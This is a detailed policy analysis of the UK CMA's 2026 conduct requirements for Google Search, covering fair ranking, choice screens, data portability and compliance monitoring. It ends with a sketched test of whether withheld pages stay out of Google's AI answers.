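The fair ranking requirement governs how Google orders search results. Far more businesses depend on their place in Google's ordinary results than could sell content for AI answers. A retailer, hotel or price comparison site, all "publishers" in the CMA's broad sense, can lose much of its trade when Google moves it down the page. Google has until 17 December 2026 to comply, according to the CMA's *Fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026), a short summary from August.

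### Why businesses distrust the ranking

Google changes its search engine constantly, and made more than 4,500 changes in 2023. Most are small, but a few times a year it makes a "core update", a broad revision of its ranking systems. It made seven in 2024 and four in 2025. Google also changes its policies, such as its rules against spam, and the design of the results page.

A business that drops in Google's results often cannot tell why. The CMA's January consultation cited a specialised search firm that said a complex update could take its staff 500 to 1,000 hours or more to deal with, and a publisher that spent about £100,000 a year on outside tools for working out how Google ranks pages. Others said sudden changes made it hard to plan staffing or forecast income.

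The most detailed complaints concerned two policies. One is Google's site reputation abuse policy, which targets websites that host another company's pages so that those pages benefit from the host's standing in search. For example, a newspaper might carry a section of discount codes run by a coupon company. After Google updated the policy in November 2024, one publisher estimated its losses at more than £1 million a year, and a coupon provider said it had lost more than 80% of its UK turnover. Stand-alone coupon sites were unaffected. Google says the policy stops sites from paying for a better position, and that thousands of users and site owners had complained about the practice.

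The other policy, SafeSearch, blurs or filters explicit content. Specialist sellers of sexual wellness products told the CMA that SafeSearch restricted their listings but not those of general retailers, such as Amazon and Boots, for the same or similar goods. They reported losing up to 20% of their sales since October 2021. One of them, Lovehoney, had spent more than £140,000 on the problem.

Google's complaint channels were little help because they let site owners report that they had fixed a problem but not argue that Google had applied a policy wrongly. One publisher asked Google six times to lift penalties from two sections of its site. Google rejected every request and gave feedback on only one, then granted a seventh for one of the sections. Google told the CMA that it had "received and addressed the complaint", but the penalty on the other section remained.

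Some publishers also suspected Google of ranking pages for commercial reasons. Their main example was the discussion site Reddit, which agreed a data partnership with Google in February 2024 and rose from 78th to third among the most visible sites in the US. Google replied that it had begun to favour first-person content in November 2023, before the deal. This timing weakens the accusation but does not settle it, because Google made a further update in August 2024.

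The CMA said it had "not seen direct evidence" that individual ranking decisions were unfair. Google's supporters emphasised this. *Response to Consultation Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* (2026), by the technology trade association CCIA, opens with the heading "Regulation without evidence of a problem". Google argued that the CMA had examined its ranking for 12 months and found nothing. But the CMA had not audited the ranking systems, and its staff told the CMA roundtable in February that they had not spot-checked the Reddit example. The lack of direct evidence of unfairness is therefore only weak evidence that the ranking is fair.

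The CMA reasoned instead that businesses invest less if they suspect Google of favouring a rival, and would invest more if Google had to show that its ranking was fair, even if the ranking stayed the same. There is little evidence for this. Google pointed out that one of the CMA's examples, a specialised search firm, had expanded into new products, which means it had invested more.

The argument about avoidable costs is stronger, because better information saves businesses work whether or not Google is fair. The CMA estimated that the whole rule would cost Google up to £15 million over five years. UK businesses spend at least several billion pounds a year on search engine optimisation, which means improving a site's position in search results. Saving less than 0.1% of that would cover the cost of the transparency duties, though nobody has measured how much the duties would save. Google called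 the cost estimate far too low, citing what it had paid for an outside monitor in a single French case.

### The draft rule of January 2026

Paragraph 1 contained definitions. Paragraph 2 applied the rule to how Google ranks and presents organic results, including those within AI answers. It also covered where organic results appear relative to AI answers and other "search features", such as maps or a panel of flights.

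Paragraph 3 excluded adverts. Before the consultation, 15 of the 25 businesses that answered the CMA on this point wanted the rule to cover paid results too, and some said users now see paid and unpaid results blended on one page. The CMA declined because an advert's position depends partly on the advertiser's bid, and because businesses had given it few specific examples of unfair treatment in paid results.

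Paragraph 4, the core of the rule, would require Google to rank results by "objective and non-discriminatory criteria". Google could not consider whether a publisher advertised with it, had other contracts with it, had opted out of AI uses or had exercised legal rights against it. It would also have to judge its own products by the same criteria as equivalent products from other companies.

Paragraph 5 required Google to publish sufficient information about its ranking and give sufficient notice of material changes. The CMA particularly wanted more detail on how Google arranges the page as a whole and how it ranks content within AI answers.

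Paragraphs 6 to 8 set up a complaints process. Publishers could complain that a ranking policy was harming a UK market, and Google would send the CMA regular summaries. If the CMA then thought the harm might be material, Google would have to investigate its own policy and publish a report with any remedies it proposed.

Paragraph 9 called for a dispute settlement mechanism for publishers that Google had manually excluded from its index, meaning that a person, not just software, had made the decision. The CMA suggested that Google could extend the mechanism it already offers in the EU.

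Google proposed a lighter package in which it would publicly commit to its existing fairness policies, publish a version of its internal policy on arranging the results page, issue an annual report and hold an annual roundtable. The CMA rejected this because Google could later rewrite its own policies and because the package did too little to inform publishers about changes.

### What the CMA changed in June

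In its final decision, *Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* (2026), the CMA kept the main duties in paragraph 4 but rewrote much of the rest.

| Subject | Draft, 28 January | Final version, 17 June |
|---|---|---|
| Territory | Publishers that make content available to UK users | Any publisher, for results shown to people in the UK |
| The two duties in paragraph 4 | Joined by "or" | Joined by "and" |
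| New features | In the notes: the rule is not meant to hinder them | In the rule: up to six months' exemption from treating Google's and rivals' products alike. In the notes: small tests before launch are exempt from the whole rule |
| Material changes | In the notes: changes that publishers can act on, or that serve a specific policy or comply with regulation | In the rule: "actionable" changes, and "significant and explainable" ones |
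| Notice | "Sufficient", which the CMA's analysis put at 30 business days | 30 business days for actionable changes, 15 for significant and explainable ones |
| Complaints about harm to markets | Any ranking policy or procedure | Material changes only, where the harm "does not reflect the purpose" of the change |
| Reports of complaints to the CMA | Regular summaries, at least quarterly under the notes | Full details if 50 publishers respond within 30 business days, with smaller numbers left to compliance reports |
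| Investigation of harm | Google investigates and publishes a report | The CMA assesses the harm and discusses remedies with Google |
| Manual penalties | No separate duty | Substantive replies to requests for reconsideration, within 14 business days under the notes |
| Manual exclusion from the index | Google must "publish" a dispute settlement mechanism | Google must "provide" one |

The CMA also removed two definitions it no longer needed and clarified in the notes that the rule covers the Discover feed. The change from "or" to "and" probably fixed a slip, since the draft could be read as letting Google choose between the two duties.

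The new definition of a material change does not cover large changes that Google cannot explain and publishers can do nothing about. Such changes fall outside both categories, so Google owes no notice of them. This could matter more as Google relies on AI systems whose effects are hard to explain. The CMA's *Notice under Section 84(3) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* partly addresses the problem by requiring Google to describe the changes it judged not to be material and give its reasons.

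Google had argued that a report on its own policies would reflect only its own perspective, and the CMA agreed that it was better placed than Google to judge harm to markets. That is sensible, but publishers lost the public report that the draft would have required from Google. The final rule does not require anyone to publish the outcome of the CMA's discussions with Google.

### A comparison site loses half its visits

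Suppose a website that compares prices for kitchen appliances gets 200,000 visits a month from Google. In spring 2027, after a core update, it gets 100,000. Google has classed the update as significant and explainable.

Google should have published what it was changing, and why, at least three weeks before the rollout began. The CMA's *Interpretative Notes in relation to the Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* also call for Google to identify, where possible, the types of publisher likely to be affected. The site might learn that Google wanted to favour pages with original product tests over pages that only list prices, but not which signals Google uses to recognise an original test. Google would also not have to explain why this particular site fell so far.

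The owner's options depend on the cause. If a Google employee had manually penalised the site, she could request reconsideration and normally expect a substantive reply within 14 business days. If Google had manually excluded the site from the index, she could also use the dispute settlement mechanism. Neither process covers changes from a core update, because software makes them.

She could still tell Google that the update had harmed a market, but Google would not have to reply. Her feedback also could not be only about how her site ranked against another. She might instead argue that comparison sites as a group had disappeared from the first page, leaving shoppers with fewer ways to find a low price. That argument could still fail if Google had announced that it meant to demote such pages, because the process covers only effects that do not reflect the purpose of the change.

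Google must pass publishers' feedback to the CMA if at least 50 of them respond within six weeks of the end of the rollout. Brands and sites with the same owner count separately, which helps large groups. But there may not be 50 comparison sites for kitchen appliances in the UK, and Lovehoney's submission on SafeSearch had only nine other signatories, although they described serious harm to their whole industry. The threshold works better for a change that hurts many kinds of site than for one that ruins a small industry. It also misses losses that appear more than six weeks after the rollout ends.

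Much of this design came from Google, which proposed a threshold of 50 complainants with similar concerns. Several businesses wanted the CMA to judge materiality by lost visibility and revenue instead. Google said assessing the effect on each complainant would be too subjective and burdensome.

The owner can also write to the CMA directly. The CMA can raise any material change with Google on its own initiative, including policies that predate the rule. Google's compliance reports must also cover feedback on a material change, even if only one publisher gives it, but the reports become annual after the first two.

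The rule does not entitle her to her old position, or to compensation for a lawful change. She would have a much stronger case if Google had demoted the site because she stopped advertising, since paragraph 4 forbids that outright. But as with demotion for opting out of AI answers, Google would probably hold the proof.

### Can Google still favour its own services?

The comparison site also competes with Google, which puts its own shopping and flight panels on the results page. Google says Search does not give Google's own content or services "special treatment in ranking". It argues that YouTube videos often appear because YouTube is popular and has relevant videos for many queries. It also says other search engines rank them at least as prominently.

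The rule addresses only part of what specialised search firms complain about. When someone searches for "flights to Lisbon", the rule covers where Google places its Flights panel relative to the ordinary links, but not how the panel looks, how much space it takes up or whether other companies can supply the prices in it. The CMA expressly allows a panel designed to contain only Google's own material.

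These exclusions matter greatly to specialised search firms. Skyscanner, a flight comparison business, has more than 160 million monthly users, according to its *Consultation on a Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement for Google* (2026). Skyscanner, Kelkoo (a shopping comparison service) and others told the CMA that Google keeps some features for itself and gives them undue prominence at the top of the page.

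At the February roundtable, a specialised search service pointed out a deeper problem with using relevance as the test. Google can offer richer features on its own page than anyone else can. If only Google can build an interactive flight panel there, an honest comparison of usefulness may always rank that panel above a plain link to Skyscanner. Google would then comply with the rule without improving Skyscanner's position.

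The CMA accepted that Google's control over these features could materially affect competition. It preferred to address this through separate measures for particular industries, which it had left for later, partly to follow the EU's investigation into Google's treatment of its own services. Separate measures make sense because a fair design for flights may not suit local tradespeople, but the CMA has postponed dealing with the complaint these firms care about most.

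AI Overviews raise a similar difficulty. When a publisher asked whether placing them at the top of the page was self-preferencing, the CMA said the rule would cover their position relative to ordinary results. But the duty of equal treatment compares Google's own products with "equivalent" ones from other companies, and no other company can put an AI answer on Google's page. The general duty to use objective criteria may therefore be more useful here.

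The six-month exemption for new features gives Google more freedom in ranking. Google said it needed time to find out where a new feature belongs on the page, which is plausible because it has no record yet of how people use it. It also wanted the exemption to cover improvements to existing features, and wanted to be able to extend the six months just by notifying the CMA. The CMA instead required Google to get approval for either. Google must limit the length and extent of any unequal treatment to what is strictly necessary.

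The Professional Publishers Association (PPA) thought this still gave Google "too much room" while AI is rapidly changing search. Six months is a long time for a seasonal business. A travel panel launched in April could take visits from comparison sites all summer before Google had to rank it by the same criteria as its rivals. The exemption does not let Google favour advertisers or punish publishers that opt out of AI answers, even during a test.

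### Would disclosure help spammers?

Google's best example of the danger is PageRank, a signal that treats links from other websites as evidence of a page's quality. Because website owners know about it, some buy links to make their pages look better than they are. Google uses other signals to detect the bought links, and it keeps those secret to stop spammers getting round them.

The CMA largely accepted this. Google does not have to disclose the indirect signals it uses to calculate ranking scores, or any information about a change that could help people manipulate the results. The exception for sensitive commercial information works as it does in the publisher requirement. The draft notes had also applied similar exceptions to Google's general account of its ranking, but in the final notes they apply only to announcements of changes.

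Google also objected to naming the publishers that a change might affect, warning that it could face defamation claims if it appeared to label them as spammers. The CMA now expects Google to identify only the types of publisher that might be affected, and only where possible.

Some roundtable participants suggested giving fuller information only to verified publishers. The CMA doubted that anyone could define "verified" without favouring established publishers over new ones. Such a scheme would also have to prevent leaks from a very large number of recipients.

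The risk of manipulation is a good reason to hide how Google detects a forbidden practice, but not to hide the prohibition itself. In 2026, Google itself gave two months' notice that it would enforce a policy against "back button hijacking", in which a site stops visitors from using the browser's back button to leave. This gave honest sites time to change their code, and spammers gained little from learning that Google disapproved of the practice.

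### How much notice is workable?

Several businesses supported a minimum of 30 business days' notice, and a few wanted three to six months for major changes. Google replied that long notice periods would delay improvements and leave users exposed to spam and malware. It accepted 30 business days for changes that publishers can act on, but proposed 15 for the rest.

The CMA adopted both figures, reasoning that extra notice has limited value to publishers that cannot respond to a change. Core updates may often fall into the category with the shorter notice period. At the roundtable, staff had told businesses to expect 30 business days' notice of core updates, but the CMA later cited a February 2026 update to Discover as a likely example of a significant and explainable change.

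The CMA's reasoning is too narrow. A business that cannot protect its ranking can still delay hiring, set aside cash or buy advertising to replace lost visits. The CMA's consultation had described how unpredictable rankings disrupt staffing and financial forecasts. Three weeks' notice allows some of this preparation, but six would allow more. The CMA said longer notice would be valuable for changes with a wider impact, but did not require it.

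### What "fair" means in a ranking

Google is supposed to rank better pages above worse ones, so a fall in a site's visits is not evidence of unfairness, even if it ruins the business. The CMA therefore listed considerations that Google must ignore and left it to judge relevance and quality.

Skyscanner, Trainline and Lovehoney were among the respondents that wanted a clearer definition of "objective", with criteria that outsiders could check. Lovehoney Group's *CMA Consultation* (2026) predicted that Google would interpret the rule "as narrowly as possible" and exploit any ambiguity. The CMA thought the word's ordinary meaning was clear enough. That is hard to accept, because the term has to cover judgements about web page quality, on which reasonable people disagree.

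If Google's SafeSearch filtered every site where most pages contain explicit material, the test would be the same for everyone, but it would catch a specialist retailer and not a department store selling an identical product. Lovehoney asked the CMA to state explicitly that Google must apply the same criteria to different kinds of third-party business. The CMA replied that paragraph 4 already covered this. Specialist retailers can use that reply to argue against Google, but they could still lose if "the same criteria" means only that Google ran the same test on every site.

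A trade association asked at the roundtable whether the rule would cover policies that discriminate in their effects. CMA staff did not answer directly. They said Google would have to show that it was complying, and gave examples of forbidden motives, such as promoting a site because of a commercial deal. They had set no threshold for how much lost traffic would count as discrimination.

The PPA wanted the CMA to judge fairness by the effect on publishers' visibility and traffic, and was disappointed that the CMA chose to examine Google's processes instead. A rule based only on outcomes would be unworkable, because any useful update moves some sites down the rankings. But checking only the process is a weak test if a criterion that looks neutral consistently favours Google's products or large retailers. The CMA could look for groups of sites that lose a lot of visibility or traffic without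 becoming less relevant to users, then ask Google to justify the criterion responsible.

It may be able to do so early, with the policies behind the original complaints. Google offered to assess whether its site reputation abuse policy, SafeSearch and the Discover update had unintended effects on UK markets, and the CMA planned to discuss specific policies with Google before the rule took effect.

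## Choice screens and data portability

The publisher and fair ranking requirements govern how Google treats websites, while the other two, on user choice and data portability, are for people who search.

### How default settings lead people to Google

People usually start a search from a browser's address bar or from the search box (widget) on a phone's home screen. Both come with a default search engine, and the CMA found that few people change it. Google owns Chrome and the Android operating system, and it has high-value agreements that encourage phone makers, mobile networks and other browser companies to make Google Search their default. Google Search is the default in Safari, Samsung Internet and Firefox.

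On an Android phone, changing the search engine in Chrome takes four to six steps, and the user has to change the search widget separately. Circle to Search, which looks up whatever the user circles on the screen, works only with Google. On a computer, if someone installs a Chrome extension that switches the search engine, Chrome shows a message encouraging them to switch back. Google says the message protects people from malware that hijacks searches. The CMA accepted that some warning was useful but thought this one could discourage people from making a change they wanted.

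Google already voluntarily shows choice screens to many Android users in the UK. The main version, introduced in 2020, lists up to 12 search engines when someone sets up a phone. In every month since April 2020, a large majority of people have picked Google, so default settings cannot be the only reason for its popularity. But the screen does not appear on Google's own Pixel phones or in Chrome on computers and Apple devices, and it leaves out AI assistants. It reaches only about 20% of the Android devices in use each year.

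Google said the CMA had calculated that 73% of Android users had already chosen a search engine on a choice screen three or more times. The CMA's document contains no such calculation. It cites a survey in which 21% of users had owned their phone for three to four years and 6% for more than five, which leaves 73%. Someone with a two-year-old phone could have seen three choice screens since 2020 only if they replace their phones often.

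### What the January draft required

The draft would have required Google to show a choice screen that users could not skip, on Android devices that come with Google Search and in Chrome on other devices. The screen would appear at first use and then at least once a year. Under the draft notes, it would list about 12 search engines, some chosen for popularity and others at random. They would appear in random order, each with a short description. Users could also look up any other approved search engine.

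Google would have to show an information screen first. The CMA's research found that some people confuse search engines with browsers. A similar screen made people pause and think about their choice in an experiment by BEUC, a European consumer organisation.

The choice would apply only to the search routes the CMA considered most important. The figures below are the CMA's published ranges for monthly UK searches.

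| Where people search | Searches a month | Effect of choosing a rival under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Widget on Android | 1–5 billion | The rival answers |
| Chrome on Android | 1–5 billion | The rival answers |
| Google Search app on Android | 1–5 billion | Google still answers, but the phone also gets the rival's app |
| Circle to Search | Up to 100 million | Google still answers |
| Chrome on computers | 1–5 billion | The rival answers, after a separate choice there |
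| Safari on Apple devices | 2–3 billion | None, because the draft did not cover other companies' browsers |

Suppose a user sets up a new Samsung phone in May and picks Ecosia, a search engine that competes with Google. Ecosia then handles her searches from the widget and in Chrome, but Samsung's own browser still uses Google. If Google shows the yearly choice screen in September, it can skip her phone because she made her choice less than six months earlier. She will see the screen the following September.

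A user could also "test-drive" a search engine such as Ecosia for about two weeks, then keep it, try another or go back to Google. The CMA based this idea partly on a field experiment by Allcott and colleagues, in which people thought better of Microsoft's Bing after using it for two weeks.

Three further duties concerned changes after setup. Android would get a single setting that changed the search engine in both the widget and Chrome. A software interface would let rival search engines check whether they were a user's default, so that they did not pester people who had already chosen them. Google could ask people to confirm a change of search engine but, under the draft notes, could not invite them to switch to Google.

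### Who would decide which search engines appear

Google would select the search engines every six months using four criteria. Each one would have to handle the full range of general searches by searching the web, and provide the experience that people expect. A significant proportion of UK users would have to regard it as a general search service, and its owner would have to run and market it with general search as "a core and central part of the service".

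These criteria left Google a lot of discretion. Which? (2026) supported the choice screen but warned that Google could exploit the vague wording to keep competitors off it. It asked the CMA to tighten the criteria and be closely involved in the first round of selection. Cooper and Arnao went further and argued that the CMA should make the decisions, because Google would otherwise define the boundaries of its own market. The draft offered some protection, since Google would have to send the CMA a copy of every rejection letter within five working days. But a rejected company would stay off the screen while the CMA looked into the rejection, possibly for the whole of that year's showing.

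Researchers who welcomed the test-drive similarly objected to letting Google decide things such as how many search engines the screen displays, according to the University of Exeter.

### What Google offered instead

Google accepted much of the draft. It was willing to make its existing choice screen compulsory and extend it to new Pixel phones and to Chrome on Apple and Windows devices. It also offered a central setting for Android and the interface for rivals.

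Google opposed showing the choice screen again after setup, saying people would be in the middle of something else and would click through without thinking. By its count, one user could see at least six pop-ups in the first two weeks after the rules took effect and at least ten over the life of a phone. Google also warned that phone makers would have to produce special UK versions of their devices, which could raise prices, and that Android and Chrome would lose ground to Apple. The CMA had not seen clear evidence that phone makers would need to change their devices, and asked them about it.

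The draft required only one search choice screen a year on each phone or copy of Chrome, with more for people who asked for a test-drive. The CMA estimated that the screen would take about 25 seconds of a person's time, worth a little under 14p. It also noted that Google regularly interrupts people with its own prompts in Chrome. The yearly screen therefore seems a small burden, although people with several devices would see it several times.

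Google's central setting was weaker than the CMA's. It would change the widget but not Chrome, because Google thought a phone setting that altered people's browser would confuse them. That concern is fair for other companies' browsers, but the draft covered only Google's own. Under Google's version, the owner of the Samsung phone could switch to Ecosia in the phone's settings and still get Google whenever she typed a search into Chrome.

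Google also argued that rivals could use their own apps to ask people to switch, as often as they liked. However, those messages would reach only people who had already installed a rival's app, whereas the yearly screen would reach people who had never heard of the alternatives.

Search companies had asked for more before the consultation. DuckDuckGo and Ecosia wanted regular choice screens on old devices as well as new ones, and wanted the choice to cover more of the ways people search on a phone. Mojeek, a smaller search engine, suggested letting people choose a search engine in the search bar each time they search.

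### How much choice screens have changed in Europe

The evidence from the EU gives little reason to expect large changes from choice screens. Cooper and Arnao cited *The Magical Number 2 (Minus Two)* (Vasquez Duque, 2025), which found that the screens required by the Digital Markets Act had reduced the market shares of Google Search and Chrome by less than 2%. The paper compared EU countries with other high-income countries before and after the Act's rules took effect in March 2024.

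Vasquez Duque used monthly figures for 2017 to early 2025 from StatCounter, which counts page views on more than 1.5 million websites. He left out places that would have distorted the comparison, such as South Korea and the Czech Republic, which have strong national search engines. He then used a statistical method called matrix completion to find patterns shared by all the countries and estimate from them what would have happened in the EU without the Act.

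Google Search's share was 0.56 percentage points lower than it would otherwise have been (95% confidence interval 0.39 to 0.71), and Chrome's was 1.80 points lower (1.41 to 2.20). The search figure is the relevant one for the CMA's proposal, so "less than 2%" makes the effect sound larger than it was. Ecosia was the only rival search engine that appeared to gain share, by less than 0.01 points.

These are changes in the share of all searches, including those by people who never saw a choice screen. DuckDuckGo told the CMA that Google had introduced the EU screens slowly and mainly on new devices, so the effect on people who did see one could be larger. Vasquez Duque mentions allegations that companies had not fully complied with the Act. He also found that the biggest shifts came in June 2024, not straight after the rules took effect, perhaps because new phones took time to reach people or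 because something else caused the shifts.

Earlier choice screens also appear to have had small effects, though. Vasquez Duque estimates that the browser choice screen the EU imposed on Microsoft in 2010 reduced Internet Explorer's market share by about two percentage points. ICLE, the law and economics research group, told the CMA that the effects of past choice screens had been modest and short-lived.

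Google lost more than ten points in Russia and Turkey, where the authorities also restricted its deals with phone makers. Turkey used no choice screen, but once phone makers there were free to choose, Huawei made the Russian search engine Yandex its default. Yandex was already well known in both countries, so a British rival could not expect the same success. But the contrast supports Cooper and Arnao's main criticism, that the CMA did nothing about Google's payments for default status.

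### Whether a small shift would be worth the cost

The CMA argued that switching is a misleading measure of success, because someone who considers the alternatives and stays with Google has still made a choice. It planned to judge the rule by people's awareness and engagement. Cooper and Arnao replied that awareness without switching does not pressure Google to improve.

Both are partly right. A person who prefers Google gains nothing by leaving it. But the CMA also expects the rule to increase competition, and that can happen only if rivals gain users or Google fears that they will. As evidence of such fear, the CMA cited "Go Big in Europe", a Google investment programme that followed the 2020 choice screens there. This comes from a brief by the US authorities suing Google, so it is one side's account.

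The CMA estimated that extending the screen to Chrome on computers and Apple devices would cost Google and users up to £25 million over five years. It calculated that 30,000 to 50,000 extra switches a year would cover this if each person who found a search engine that suited them better gained £149 a year. The CMA expected more switches, because earlier studies had found that around 1% of people switch when they see a choice screen. That would be 150,000 to 250,000 switches across the 15 million to 25 million extra devices in its calculation.

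The £149 is the weakest part of this estimate. It comes from a small sample of people using Microsoft Edge on computers, who valued Bing above Google by the equivalent of $7.56 a fortnight. The CMA acknowledged that people who switch because of a choice screen probably care less about the difference, but the benefits would still cover the costs if the true value were about £50. A bigger doubt is whether 1% would keep switching every year, since many people would be seeing the same question for the third or fourth time. The estimate also left out costs to phone makers.

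### The September proposal and AI assistants

The January criteria left it unclear whether an AI assistant could appear on the choice screen. People use ChatGPT to draft letters and write code as well as to look things up, so Google could have argued that general search was not central to it. OpenAI (2026), which makes ChatGPT, objected that the criteria were too open-ended. It said ChatGPT works very much like AI Overviews and AI Mode, both of which the CMA counts as general search.

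In *Submission to the Competition and Markets Authority*, an anonymous respondent wanted separate choice screens for search engines and AI chatbots, because chatbots do not provide the list of links people expect from a search. That expectation is changing. In a September 2025 Which? survey, just over half of UK adults said they used AI tools to search for products, services and advice. Google's results page also now opens with an AI answer for many searches.

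On 23 September 2026 the CMA proposed to let AI assistants onto the choice screen if they meet certain criteria, including technical and security requirements. It kept the choice at first use and the yearly prompt that Google had opposed. Under an added condition, Google would have to make sure that every company on the screen credits publishers' content fairly and gives people an easy way to reach the source.

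The new condition would extend a version of Google's attribution duty to companies that the CMA has not designated. An AI company could avoid the duty by staying off the choice screen, but would then give up a prominent place on millions of phones. Publishers would benefit, since the publisher requirement covers only Google. However, Google would be checking how well its competitors treat their sources while running its own AI search product. If Google also decides who qualifies, as in the January draft, it would have one more reason to turn a competitor down.

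AI assistants may also make the choice screen less important. The CMA's *Proposed User Choice CR roundtable summary* records that a publisher at the February roundtable asked what would happen as assistants moved from the browser to the device. Someone who asks her phone's built-in assistant a question uses neither the widget nor the address bar, so her choice of search engine may not affect the answer.

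Among the respondents, the CMA lists Google and its larger rivals, Chamber of Progress, the Council of AI, and smaller companies such as Karma Search. The CMA has not yet announced a decision.

### Sending search data to another company

Google keeps a record of what signed-in users search for and which results they open, unless they turn this off. The data portability requirement concerns Google's Data Portability API, a tool that lets people send a copy of this record to another company. Google must offer the tool in the EU under the Digital Markets Act and had extended it to the UK voluntarily.

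A rewards app, for example, might give people shopping vouchers in return for their search history, which it uses to find out what they are thinking of buying. For someone who joins, the process works like this:

1. The app sends her to a Google page, where she signs in. The app does not see her password.
2. Google lists the kinds of data the app wants. She can agree to share her search history and refuse the rest.
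3. She decides whether the app may collect the data once, or repeatedly for 30 or 180 days.
4. The app requests a copy, and Google's systems put the records into a file.
5. The app downloads the file through a temporary link. If she has allowed repeated access, it can come back for newer records until the permission runs out or she cancels it.

The app might offer her a discount at a sports shop because she has compared running shoes several times this week. Without the tool, she would have to download her history from Google and upload it to the app herself, and repeat this whenever the app needed newer data.

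### Why the CMA made a voluntary tool compulsory

In its January consultation document, *Data portability conduct requirement*, the CMA said the requirement could help more people earn money from their data and save time moving it. The CMA also said that companies in search and related activities could offer cheaper or better services, and that investment in new services could increase.

The last benefit best explains the need for a legal duty. The rewards app depends entirely on Google's tool. If Google were free to withdraw the tool in the UK, the app's owners would take a large risk by hiring staff and signing up shops, and investors would know this. A binding rule reduces that risk even if the tool stays the same.

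Google had already built the tool and, unsurprisingly, did not object. It called the proposal proportionate and consistent with its obligations elsewhere. Which? described the measure as low-cost and low-risk, with a limited but positive effect.

The requirement that the CMA imposed in June took effect in September, so Google is now legally required to provide the tool, which was previously optional. Companies that rely on the tool can now complain to the CMA if Google doesn't comply.

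The rule is unlikely to do much for rival search engines. They improve their results by studying what huge numbers of people search for and click on, and they would have to persuade those people one by one to share their histories. Which? pointed out, and the CMA acknowledged, that few rival search companies had used the tool so far. Cooper and Arnao cited research showing that businesses struggle to process the unstructured data that customers bring them.

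Which? wanted the CMA to move on quickly to requiring Google to share search data, including data from its web index, directly with competitors, without each user having to act. Such a measure would do far more for competition, but it would also raise harder privacy questions because users would not have asked Google to share their searches.

### Keeping the data safe

A search history can reveal an illness, a pregnancy or money troubles that a person has told nobody about. The tool's main protection is that it transfers no data until the user agrees, and the user can limit which kinds of data are shared and how long access lasts. Google also vets apps before they can request sensitive data. This keeps out some dishonest companies, but it also gives Google a say over businesses that may compete with it.

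These safeguards work less well after the data has left Google. If the user of the rewards app cancels her permission, the app cannot collect new data, but it keeps the file it downloaded. She would have to ask the company to delete it, and UK data protection law gives her the right to do this in many circumstances. The Information Commissioner's Office can act against a company that misuses the data, but it cannot make a leaked search history private again.

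She also has fairly coarse control over which data she shares. She can refuse to share her YouTube history, but if she shares her search history, the app receives her searches about a medical symptom along with those about running shoes. She can delete individual searches from her Google account first, but few people are likely to check months of records before claiming a £5 voucher.

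## How compliance is checked and enforced

To check compliance with the three requirements it imposed in June 2026, the CMA relies first on Google's own account. For each requirement, Google must appoint a "nominated officer" who monitors compliance and sends the CMA regular reports. The officer must declare that they have taken reasonable steps to make sure each report is complete and accurate. The CMA can then demand more evidence, investigate and impose fines. Many publishers also wanted an outsider to inspect Google's systems at the start, and in January the CMA agreed.

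### The independent audit the CMA dropped

The January draft of the publisher requirement gave Google one month to submit an implementation plan and six months to comply. Google would then report to the CMA every six months and publish a non-confidential version of each report at the same time. The reports would include the number of publishers using the controls and details of any cases where a contract with Google governed a publisher's choice.

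The CMA also proposed a baseline audit by a "skilled person", an outside expert who reports on a designated firm under section 79 of the 2024 Act. The audit would include adversarial testing, in which the auditor tries to make withheld content appear in AI answers. The CMA accepted that an outside auditor could cost Google more than an internal one, but it saw "intrinsic value" in independence because publishers did not trust Google to apply its controls as it said it did.

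Google called the audit inefficient and disproportionate, and argued that its internal processes and governance should be enough to show compliance. Seven respondents, including the Financial Times, DMG Media and Cloudflare, supported independent scrutiny. The PPA had earlier warned that "self policing alone would not be sufficient".

In June the CMA dropped the audit, reasoning that Google's plan and regular reports made it unnecessary. This is hard to follow, because the January draft already included a plan and regular reports, and the CMA still thought publishers needed an audit. The CMA can commission a skilled person's report if it has concerns, but a fault inside Google's systems is difficult to notice from outside, so it might never find out about one.

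The CMA relaxed other parts of the monitoring too. The *Publisher CR Compliance Reporting Notice* (2026) mentions adversarial testing only as an example of how Google might check its controls. Google must describe the methods and results of any audits it carries out, but it does not have to do any. It must still supply data on how publishers use each control, but it no longer has to give details of contracts that restrict that use. Without those details, low uptake will be harder to interpret, but the CMA plans to monitor deals between Google and publishers separately.

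The public will also wait longer for information, because Google no longer has to publish a version of each report when it submits the full one. The CMA expects to read the report first, then tell Google in a further notice what to publish.

### Deadlines for the three requirements

| | Publisher | Fair ranking | Data portability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imposed | 3 June 2026 | 17 June 2026 | 17 June 2026 |
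| Written plan | Within one month | Within one month | None specified |
| In force | 3 December 2026, or 3 March 2027 for page-level control | 17 December 2026 | 17 September 2026 |
| First report due | 3 January 2027 | 17 January 2027 | 6 March 2027 |
| Second report due | 3 July 2027 | 17 July 2027 | 6 March 2028 |
| Later reports | Yearly | Yearly | Yearly |

The first publisher report covers 3 June to 3 December 2026, a period that includes six months of preparation but only one day of compliance. The first report on the controls in regular use is due in July 2027 and will cover only three months of page-level control. The next is due in July 2028. The CMA says reporting will be yearly only if it is generally satisfied with Google's compliance.

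The CMA's *Fair ranking CR compliance reporting notice* (2026) requires Google's fair ranking reports to give the percentage of requests to reconsider manual penalties that it took more than 14 business days to answer. Google must also report how many publishers used the dispute settlement mechanism and what proportion of them got back into the index. For each material change, it must state the largest share of UK search traffic it used for testing before launch. These figures will show whether the complaints processes work, but not whether the ranking itself is fair.

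Data portability needs less supervision because, under the CMA's *Data portability CR notice*, Google can comply by offering its EU tool in the UK on the same terms and to the same standard. The CMA's *Data portability compliance reporting notice* (2026) follows the EU's reporting calendar to reduce Google's work. It asks for monthly figures such as how often the tool was available, how many people started an export and what percentage of exports finished within 24 hours.

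Publishers might be no better off even if Google complies fully with the publisher requirement, so the CMA has a separate duty to review whether the requirement is effective. The CMA plans to look at which kinds of publisher use the controls, what happens to their traffic and how many links AI answers contain.

### Testing whether a withheld page stays out

In an adversarial test, the owner of the gardening site could publish a short article about a wisteria at Tarn Lodge, a house she has invented, and write that the plant had 1,347 flower clusters in May. No other site would mention the house.

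1. Before she opts out, a tester asks Google how many flower clusters the Tarn Lodge wisteria had, and checks that the AI answer gives 1,347. If Google never used the page in the first place, its absence later would prove nothing.
2. The owner withholds the page from AI answers and changes the number to 1,362. Until page-level control arrives, she has to put the page in a directory of its own. She waits until the preview in the ordinary results shows the new number, which confirms that Google has crawled the page again.
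3. The tester asks the question several hundred times from the UK, on different days and in different words, in both AI Overviews and AI Mode. Some questions name the website or ask for a summary of the article, to put more pressure on the control.
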